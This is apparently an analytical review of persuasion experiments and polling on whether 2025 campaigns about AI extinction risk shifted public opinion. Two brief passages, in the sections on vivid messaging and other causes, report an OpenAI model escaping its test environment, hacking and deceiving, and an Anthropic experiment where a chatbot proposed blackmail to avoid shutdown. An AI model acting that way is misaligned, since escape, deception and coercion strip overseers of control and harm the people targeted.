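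The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and Kestin and Soares calculated means from the midpoints. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
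|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about it before. All the groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more.

The changes are less precise than they look. Nine of the 15 people with little familiarity moved up, and for the group's mean to rise by 12 points, those nine must have moved by about 20 points each, or roughly one step on the answer scale. The mean among experts fell because two people each moved down by about one step. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have given more weight to a counterargument that Kestin raised, that chatbots trained on human writing might be better at understanding human values,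 but with only two people the fall could as easily be chance.

The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 8,600 surveys. But a wish to please the speaker would also push answers up, and people who had just listened to Soares for an hour could easily guess which answer he hoped for. The survey was anonymous, which Kestin and Soares say reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it.

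A control group, such as a similar audience surveyed before and after a talk on another subject, would have helped to show whether people had been persuaded or were only being polite. Soares also had an interest in the result, since he gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The paper does, however, report the fall among experts and list most of these weaknesses.

The audience was also unusual, because people chose to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Their average estimate beforehand was about twice the 26% that Rethink Priorities found among American adults in 2023 for extinction by 2100. The matched sample includes only about half of the roughly 180 people in the room. Another 40 answered only beforehand, and if they were less persuaded than the rest, the true effect on the audience was smaller than measured.

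Before the event, 93% of participants already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so agreement had little room to rise. Afterwards 96% agreed, a difference of two people. Strong agreement grew more, from 73% to 85%. Agreeing with the statement doesn't commit anyone to act, however, and Kestin and Soares did not ask whether participants planned to do anything.

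### Headlines and a control group

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) gives much stronger evidence that the argument itself changes beliefs. It reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only their subject would differ between groups.

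In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk raised people's average rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step. The third experiment found a rise of 0.25 on the same scale and 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 10. Relative to the length of the scale, the rise on the longer scale was about half as large.

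That last result was no longer significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none of the effects were real, chance alone would make three or four look significant at the usual threshold.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, as critics of the extinction argument often say. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed ratings of those harms.

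| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | May 2024 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they happened | May 2024 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
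| Impact if they happened | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one result suggests that the extinction argument distracts people from AI's present harms, and it did not recur in the larger experiment a month later. Worry about extinction seems to add to people's other worries about AI rather than replace them. Even people who had just read about existential risk thought AI was much more likely to cause everyday harm than an existential catastrophe.

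The experiments cannot settle the whole dispute about distraction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even if individual readers can worry about both extinction and other harms, institutions could still let extinction crowd out the other harms when they set agendas, fund research or decide what to regulate.

Hoes and Gilardi also noticed a flaw in their first experiment. They had asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, but a person can believe that AI could end humanity without expecting it to. In the third experiment, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact separately. The existential headlines still had their clearest effect on beliefs about capability, which are the least useful of the three to a campaigner. They also included questions about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI development,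 though their article focuses on beliefs.

### Single arguments, and arguments against them

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or a substantial loss of human power, then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated it again. In the main survey, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was 1.3 points. With about 500 people, the gap between the shares who raised and lowered their estimates is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

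One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, yet it was among the least effective at raising their estimates of the risk. People's ratings of how convincing a message is are evidently a poor guide to whether it changes their minds.

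In the first, much smaller round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. People were not randomly assigned to the rounds, but the reversal is large. A campaign's message may lose much of its effect when newspapers quote a critic beside it. A reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which is close to what happened at Harvard, where Soares could answer Kestin's objections immediately.

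People who work on AI may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and professionals and randomly gave them one of four texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the test could have detected only a large effect. The result fits the lack of an increase among Harvard's ten experts, though both groups are too small to show that these arguments don't affect experts.

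### Measured change and claimed change

Larger effects tend to come from studies without a control group. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed each of 350 Americans one of seven articles or videos, with 50 people per item. Average estimates of the chance of extinction rose by 4 to 11 points, depending on the item, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The largest rise in the estimates followed Yudkowsky's essay in Time calling for AI development to be shut down.

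By the Observatory's usual measure, based on the three causes of extinction that people list, awareness rose in about 30% to 52% of participants. This is unsurprising, because they had just read or watched something about AI ending humanity. The result shows that they understood the material, but the effect may not have lasted until the next day.

Asking people whether they have changed their minds produces even higher figures. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they were more concerned. At Harvard, only 33% raised their estimate after more than an hour. Harvard's wide answer ranges will have hidden some small changes, but people who have just read a warning may also say it affected them because that seems the natural response, so comparing their answers from before and after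 is a better test.

### One month later

The oldest of these studies is the only one with a delayed follow-up. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) describes a test that the blogger Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, ran on his own readers. He assigned each reader one of five essays based on the last digit of their date of birth, which is almost as good as assigning them at random. Four essays argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth, on whether we live in a simulation, served as a placebo.

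Concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Among people with only a little familiarity, it rose by 0.8 points, although the difference could be due to chance. Expressing each study's result as a share of its answer scale allows a rough comparison of the studies.

| Study | What people met | Comparison | Immediate rise, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
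| Slate Star Codex | A long essay | Before and after, with a placebo essay | 6% |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | A group that read nothing | 3–7% |
| AI Impacts | One short argument | Before and after, with a decoy | 1% |
| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion | Before and after only | 6% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | An article or video | Before and after only | 4–15% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the scales measure different things, such as probability and concern. Still, exposing people to the argument once usually shifted their answers by well under a tenth of the scale.

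A month later, about two-thirds of the effect in Alexander's test remained, and people who had read about AI were still more concerned than those who had read the placebo. If that held for other audiences, most of a campaign's effect would last at least a month.

There are good reasons to doubt that the effect would hold so well. By one commenter's count, 3,627 people took the first survey and 2,347 the second, so more than a third dropped out. If people the essays didn't convince were less likely to come back, the follow-up overstates how much of the effect lasted. The participants also liked Alexander's writing enough to read his blog, and 60% already knew the debate fairly well. Another commenter wondered whether the experiment would work for somebody "less beloved". Many readers could tell that their essay was meant to persuade them, and some may have remembered that a month later.

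Alexander's test also took place six years before ChatGPT. Someone who reads a warning about AI now will soon see other news about it, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. None of the newer studies included a delayed follow-up, so nobody knows how long the effect of a book, a video or a petition lasted in 2025.

### What people say would make them act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, finishing the day before the Statement on Superintelligence came out. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

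Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the strongest and the weakest. Each person saw each message about three times on average. A message scored well if people picked it as the strongest more often than as the weakest. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

Jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. In the detailed results, existential risk was last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics".

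The method ranks messages against each other, so one theme would come first and another last even if all six moved people to act, or none did. Trippenbach and colleagues had no group that saw only the existential messages and no control group that saw none. They measured people's guesses about what would move them to act, and did not count signatures or letters. People in the AI Impacts survey found the decoy compelling but were not persuaded by it, which suggests that such guesses can be wrong.

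The researchers' focus groups raise a similar doubt about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs might therefore win a comparison and still produce few petitions. Children may be a safer theme for a campaign, because all three messages about them did well. Each theme had so few messages that one bad one could lower its average, as a line about a chatbot used as a therapist did for mental health.

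Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public on AI risk, and they take the danger of extinction seriously. They argue that campaigners should start with harms people can picture in their own lives, build demand for regulation, and direct that demand towards measures that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety testing and independent audits. They admit that such a campaign could stop at minor measures, like age limits on chatbots.

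They also argue that a message as stark as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book may backfire, because people avoid reminders of death and struggle to engage with dangers they have never experienced. They base this argument on psychological research on other subjects and acknowledge that nobody had tested it directly for AI. The exposure studies give the argument little support. None of the Harvard newcomers lowered their estimates, and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made readers take the danger slightly more seriously.

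The two kinds of result are compatible because an argument can persuade people that AI might kill everyone and still be less likely than an argument about their children to get them to write a letter. Trippenbach and colleagues have reasonable evidence that extinction is a weaker theme than others when they compete, but not that it fails to persuade people.

### Making the danger concrete

If extinction is too abstract, campaigners could try to make it more concrete. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a harm from AI, such as a deepfake or a chemical weapon. Some stories followed one victim, and others gave statistics about the same problem. Both kinds raised concern, but stories about one victim raised it more, apparently because readers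 found them more vivid.

The most compelling story in the experiment was about a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one that described a hypothetical future instead of a real event. Extinction has no victims yet, but a story about imagined victims can evidently be compelling too. This may help explain the appeal of a detailed scenario like *AI 2027*.

Describing real events may be even more persuasive. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI. The first script supported its warning of catastrophe by quoting the heads of AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second replaced the quotations with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked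 others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The catastrophes now seemed plausible, whereas the first groups had seen them as scaremongering.

AI Impacts also found that expert opinion was the least effective of its arguments at raising people's estimates of the risk. This may be partly because the text mentioned a 5% chance of extinction, which was lower than many readers' own estimates. If warnings from authorities are generally unpersuasive, though, a campaign built on famous signatories will attract journalists more easily than it changes minds.

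Engagious is a messaging firm and gives no figures for the size of the effect. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, and the second version included an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction. The incident probably accounts for much of the effect, but the focus groups cannot show how much.

In the first round, participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. This fits YouGov's finding that more people want regulation than fear extinction. The policies included government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies, but not a ban on superintelligence. People would have to give up much more under a ban, and their support for one might depend more on whether they believe in the danger.

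## Whether the campaigns of 2025 moved opinion

Campaigners and their opponents have both suggested that the campaigns changed minds. MIRI (2025) told its donors that people now seemed "much more aware of the issue" of superintelligence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for negative feeling about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Neither is neutral, since MIRI was raising money and Sacks had launched his own political fund.

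To credit a campaign with a change in opinion, an observer needs evidence of four things:

- opinion changed by more than chance would explain;
- the change came after the campaign began;
- enough people met the campaign, directly or second-hand, to produce a change of that size;
- opinion would have changed less without the campaign.

The last is the hardest to establish, because polls cannot measure what Americans would have thought if the book had never come out. Researchers have to estimate that from a comparison, such as a group of people the campaign did not reach or an opinion it did not try to change.

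Concern about human extinction from AI rose in YouGov's American polls from 36% in December 2024 to 45% in April 2026. Polls show much less change in support for a ban. British support was 60% both in 2023 and just before ControlAI's public launch, and no later British poll seems to have repeated the question. In the AI Policy Institute's American polls, support rose clearly only when the alternative was no regulation. The tests below therefore mostly concern fear of extinction.

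### The order of events

The two best-known campaign polls cannot show the effect of the campaigns they accompanied, because the interviews ended before ControlAI went public and before FLI launched the Statement on Superintelligence. Some respondents to FLI's poll could have heard of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which had been out for about two weeks, but no earlier poll used the same questions, so there is no baseline for comparison.

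The Yahoo/YouGov poll was well timed, with interviews beginning the day after the Statement's launch, but it also has no earlier wave for comparison. The share who thought AI was likely to destroy humanity could have been 53% in September too.

That leaves the questions that YouGov repeated. The table sets two of them beside the campaigns.

| Period | Campaign event | Concerned about extinction | Expect negative effects on society |
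|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to March 2025 | ControlAI's public launch, in Britain | 36% to 37% | 34% to 40% |
| March to June 2025 | *AI 2027* | 37% to 43% | 40% to 47% |
| June 2025 to April 2026 | The book and the Statement | 43% to 45% | 47% to 46% |

In YouGov's polling, most of the rise in fear of extinction came between March and June, before either the book or the Statement was published. Only *AI 2027* and the general news came in those months. The book and the Statement, the two campaigns aimed most directly at the public, came in the last period, when concern rose by two points, which could easily be chance.

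In January 2026, however, YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) found that 49% expected AI to have negative effects on society, up from 45% in August 2025. The first change is within the margin of error, but the share who answered "very negative" also rose, from 20% to 27%. The second change is about three standard errors after allowing for the weights, and is the clearest shift in either series after the book and the Statement came out.

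Much of the increase had disappeared by April, when the "very negative" share was down to 24%. Among adults under 30, the total expecting negative effects rose from 44% in August to 56% in January, then fell back to 44%. Something had upset people that winter, but it was not necessarily a campaign. Most of the other questions in the January survey were about Elon Musk and what AI tools should be allowed to do, including making "undressed" images of real people, which gives some idea of what was in the news. The published results include no question on extinction, so they cannot show whether that fear jumped too.

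### Extinction fear compared with general unease

A campaign about extinction should raise fear of extinction more than it raises general unease about AI. If both go up by the same amount, a broader cause is more likely. Subtracting the change in the second series from the change in the first gives a rough test:

- March to June 2025: 6 − 7 = −1 point;
- June 2025 to April 2026: 2 − (−1) = +3 points;
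- December 2024 to April 2026: 9 − 12 = −3 points.

There is no sign that fear of extinction rose more than general unease in spring 2025. It rose slightly more in the period of the book and the Statement, as campaigners would hope, but over the whole 16 months general unease grew more. The result depends on the starting date, which is a reason not to rely on any of the three comparisons.

Sampling error is another reason for caution. Each of the first two differences would have a margin of error of about ±8 points if the two answers were unrelated. The margin is narrower because the same people answered both questions, so their answers are correlated. YouGov has not published the correlation, but at a plausible value of 0.4 the margin would be about ±6 points. The spring difference of −1 is then compatible with an extra rise of five points, and the difference of +3 is compatible with no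 extra rise.

Even exact figures would not settle whether the campaigns moved opinion, because general unease about AI is an imperfect comparison. People persuaded by a campaign that AI might kill everyone will presumably also expect it to be bad for society, so subtracting general unease removes part of the campaign's own effect. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give this some support, since headlines about extinction also raised one rating of AI's present harms.

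The test also assumes that the two opinions would have moved together without a campaign, but opinions about AI don't always do so. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Because opinions about AI can move separately, the two in the test could also have risen for separate reasons. The comparison makes a campaign effect in spring 2025 less likely but doesn't rule it out.

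### How many people met the campaigns

No pollster seems to have published a survey asking adults whether they had heard of the book or the Statement, which would be the simplest evidence of exposure. The available figures come mostly from the campaigners and are for views, rankings or interviews.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and early 2026. The group got far more views by paying established creators, with 1.6 million for one collaboration and 1.8 million for a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow. If each of those 3.4 million views had come from a different American adult, the two videos would have reached about 1.3% of the country's roughly 265 million adults. The true share must be lower, because some viewers live abroad, some are children and some will have watched both.

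Viewers may not have received a consistent message. Hank Green, the creator of SciShow, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he took other views seriously.

ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* describes the group more broadly as helping "hundreds of thousands of people" to understand the risks. Even 500,000 people would be less than 1% of British adults, and ControlAI was also working in the United States. In April 2026 its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, still spoke of a "massive awareness gap with the public". He was explaining why the group needed creators, but the remark suggests that the previous year's campaign had not reached most people.

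The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI did not publish sales figures in its account of the launch, but said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. Even half a million readers, which would be a remarkable success for a book of this kind, would be only about 0.2% of American adults.

Interviews must have reached many more people than the book did. A newsletter from MIRI (2025) lists CNN, ABC, NPR, CBS and popular podcasts among the outlets that had interviewed the authors, and MIRI puts the total audience in the millions. People heard about the Statement through ordinary news coverage. O'Brien (2025) covered it for the Associated Press, which supplies stories to newspapers and websites across the country, and led with Prince Harry and Meghan. A large share of adults may have seen a headline like that, but fewer will have read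 on to the argument.

Internet search data would only partly fill the gap. They show when interest in a phrase peaked, but not how many people had heard of it or what they thought.

### What a limited reach can do to a national poll

The effect of a campaign on a national figure depends on how many people it reaches and how far it moves them:

change in the national figure = share of adults reached × average change among them

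Suppose a campaign reached 5% of adults and raised the share of them concerned about extinction by 12 points. The national share would rise by 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 points. The 12-point figure is generous, because it comes from the newcomers at the Harvard talk, whose average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by that much after more than an hour with one of the book's authors. It is used here for convenience, since a change in people's estimates of the chance of extinction is on a different scale from a change in the share who are concerned.

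Two ordinary YouGov polls could not detect a rise of 0.6 points. With a margin of ±4 in each, the standard error of the difference between them is 2.89 points. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true change must be about 2.8 times the standard error:

2.8 × 2.89 = 8.1 points

Detecting a change of 0.6 points would require a standard error 13.5 times smaller. Each poll would therefore need about 180 times as many respondents, roughly 200,000 instead of 1,100.

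| Share of adults reached | Average change among them | Change in the national figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 points | 0.1 points |
| 5% | 12 points | 0.6 points |
| 60% | 2 points | 1.2 points |
| 20% | 12 points | 2.4 points |
| 50% | 12 points | 6.0 points |
| 67% | 12 points | 8.0 points |

The third row might describe a story that most people see briefly in the news and few think about for long. It would shift opinion twice as much as the intense campaign in the second row, but the polls wouldn't detect that shift either.

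This arithmetic weakens both the claim that the book and the Statement failed and the claim that *AI 2027* caused the six-point rise of spring 2025. The book and the Statement could have raised worry by 0.6 points without a visible jump in the polls. That would mean about 1.6 million more worried adults, which most campaigners would count as a success. To produce the six-point rise directly, *AI 2027*, a long online document from a small forecasting group, would have had to reach half of all American adults within three months and move them as much as an evening with Soares moved the newcomers at Harvard. The true rise could be smaller, given the sampling error, but even a two-point rise would have required it to reach one adult in six.

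### The best case for an effect

The result most favourable to the campaigns comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which asks Americans to name possible causes of human extinction without giving them a list. The share naming AI rose from 15% in April 2024 to 24% in December 2025, weeks after the Statement. An open question measures what comes to mind, which frequent media mentions should affect sooner than they affect considered judgement. Naming AI also required respondents to make the connection campaigners wanted, between AI and human extinction, and not just to dislike AI.

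However, the rise could have come at any point in the 20 months between the waves, and people who take paid online studies may not be typical of the public. The share had also grown by five points in the four months to April 2023, long before any of these campaigns.

Republicans' concern about extinction rose by 13 points between March 2025 and April 2026. Yet in YouGov's *AI* (2026), 41% of them expected AI to have negative effects on society, slightly fewer than the 45% in YouGov's August 2025 poll. A specific warning from people whom conservatives trust, such as Steve Bannon, could explain this difference. But the two comparisons start five months apart, so Republicans may have already become more worried about extinction by the summer of 2025, when general unease was also rising.

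Campaigners can also argue that surveys would miss much of their influence. Someone who hears a colleague repeat a point from a CNN interview may become more worried and still truthfully say they have never heard of the book. The polls also became news. Android Central (2025), a website about phones, reported on the Yahoo poll, and some readers may have found the idea of extinction more respectable after learning how many others took it seriously.

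Indirect influence of this kind is plausible, and if it occurred, comparing people who had heard of the book with people who had not would understate the book's effect. But its plausibility is not evidence that it occurred, because any campaign could use the same argument to claim credit for any change in opinion that followed it.

### Other causes

Fear for jobs grew more than any other worry that pollsters tracked, rising 14 points in under a year in Quinnipiac University's polls (2026). In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI development was moving too fast, and that young adults were more likely than older ones to worry about AI replacing jobs they depended on. Fear for jobs is therefore a good explanation for the growth of general unease in 2026, but it fits the spring of 2025 poorly, because workers' fears for their own industries had fallen by then.

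Reports of chatbots harming their users probably contributed too, but the best-known case came too late to explain the June figures. In August 2025 the parents of a Californian teenager sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. By April 2026, 43% of Americans were very concerned that AI would worsen mental health problems, but this ranked only thirteenth of the 15 dangers YouGov asked about. Deepfakes came first, with 63%, and a decline of human oversight in decision-making came second, with 57%. The concern about oversight is close to the campaigners' theme of losing control, although people may have been thinking of everyday automated decisions, such as the rejection of a loan application.

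The release of new AI models fits the timing of the change in opinion in spring 2025 better than the campaigns do. In May, Google released Veo 3, which generates realistic video with sound, and the share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose by five points between March and June. More capable systems could also make extinction from AI seem less far-fetched, even to people who never hear the argument that it could happen.

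Campaigning and news about models are not fully separate causes, however. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a video in which Drew Spartz, a YouTuber who covers AI safety, discusses an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. In the experiment, a chatbot raised the idea of blackmailing people so that they would not switch it off. The video did poorly until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from Anthropic's paper, and it then drew 10 million views. If some viewers became more worried, both Anthropic's finding and Spartz's video would deserve some of the credit.

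Party politics may have changed who was uneasy about AI without changing how many people were. By October 2025 the White House had openly sided against the campaigners. Transformer notes that one senior official had dismissed "existential risk" and that Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering after one of its executives warned about AI's risks. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the share of Democrats expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 43% to 51%, while the Republican share fell by four points. This 12-point shift in the gap between the parties is suggestive at best, at about 1.7 standard errors. Politics explains less of the rise in extinction fear up to April 2026, because that rise was about the same in both parties.

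It is also possible that the rise in 2025 had no special cause. YouGov found 46% of Americans concerned about extinction in April 2023, one point more than after the campaigns of 2025. Worry may have faded in 2024 as people got used to chatbots, then returned once AI was constantly in the news again. On the available evidence, this general return of worry is the most likely explanation for most of the rise. The campaigns probably made a small contribution, but nobody can separate it out.

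### Studies that could have settled the question

A panel study interviews the same people more than once, which removes the chance differences between two samples. In a 2026 panel study by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 93% of the people from the first wave, 1,241 in all, answered again about four months later. The margin of error on the change in opposition to data centres was ±4.9 points when Annenberg compared the two samples and ±3.6 when it compared each person's two answers.

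That gain in precision is useful but would not reveal an effect of 0.6 points. The larger advantage is that a panel can connect each person's change of mind with what that person has seen. A panel for the book and the Statement could have worked as follows:

1. In August 2025, ask several thousand adults about extinction, a ban on superintelligence, and a worry that the campaigns did not address, such as deepfakes.
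2. In November, put the same questions to the same people.
3. Then ask whether they have heard of the book or the Statement, and include an invented title to identify people who claim to recognise everything.
4. Compare people who had and had not heard of them but gave similar answers in August.
5. Interview everyone again in the spring to see whether any difference lasted.

Even this panel could not settle whether a book about extinction made people more worried, because those who notice it may already be growing more worried for other reasons. A campaign could address this by randomly choosing half of the country's regions and advertising there a month or two before the rest. National news, new models and party politics would affect all the regions, so any extra rise in worry in the early ones would come from the advertising.

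Testing a campaign's effect by running it earlier in some regions than in others would require a large but feasible sample. YouGov's first poll on extinction, in 2023, had 20,810 respondents. A poll of that size, split evenly between early and late regions, could reliably detect a difference of about 2.5 percentage points. The smallest detectable difference would actually be somewhat larger, since people in the same region tend to resemble each other. Only an intense campaign would produce such a difference, for instance by reaching half the adults in the early regions and shifting opinion among them by five points. Concentrating a national advertising budget on a few areas would make that easier.

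The regional design suits paid advertising and local radio. It would not have worked for the Statement, which reached every region on the same morning, or for interviews on national television. To test the effect of ControlAI's launch, pollsters could have asked the same questions in Britain and Germany before and after February 2025, since ControlAI expanded to Germany only later. This comparison would have been less reliable than random assignment because countries differ in many ways, but it would have required adding only a few questions to existing surveys.

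All these designs require measuring opinion before the campaign starts. In December 2025, when the book had been on sale for 11 weeks, MIRI listed among its staffing needs someone to assess which of its arguments and messages worked.
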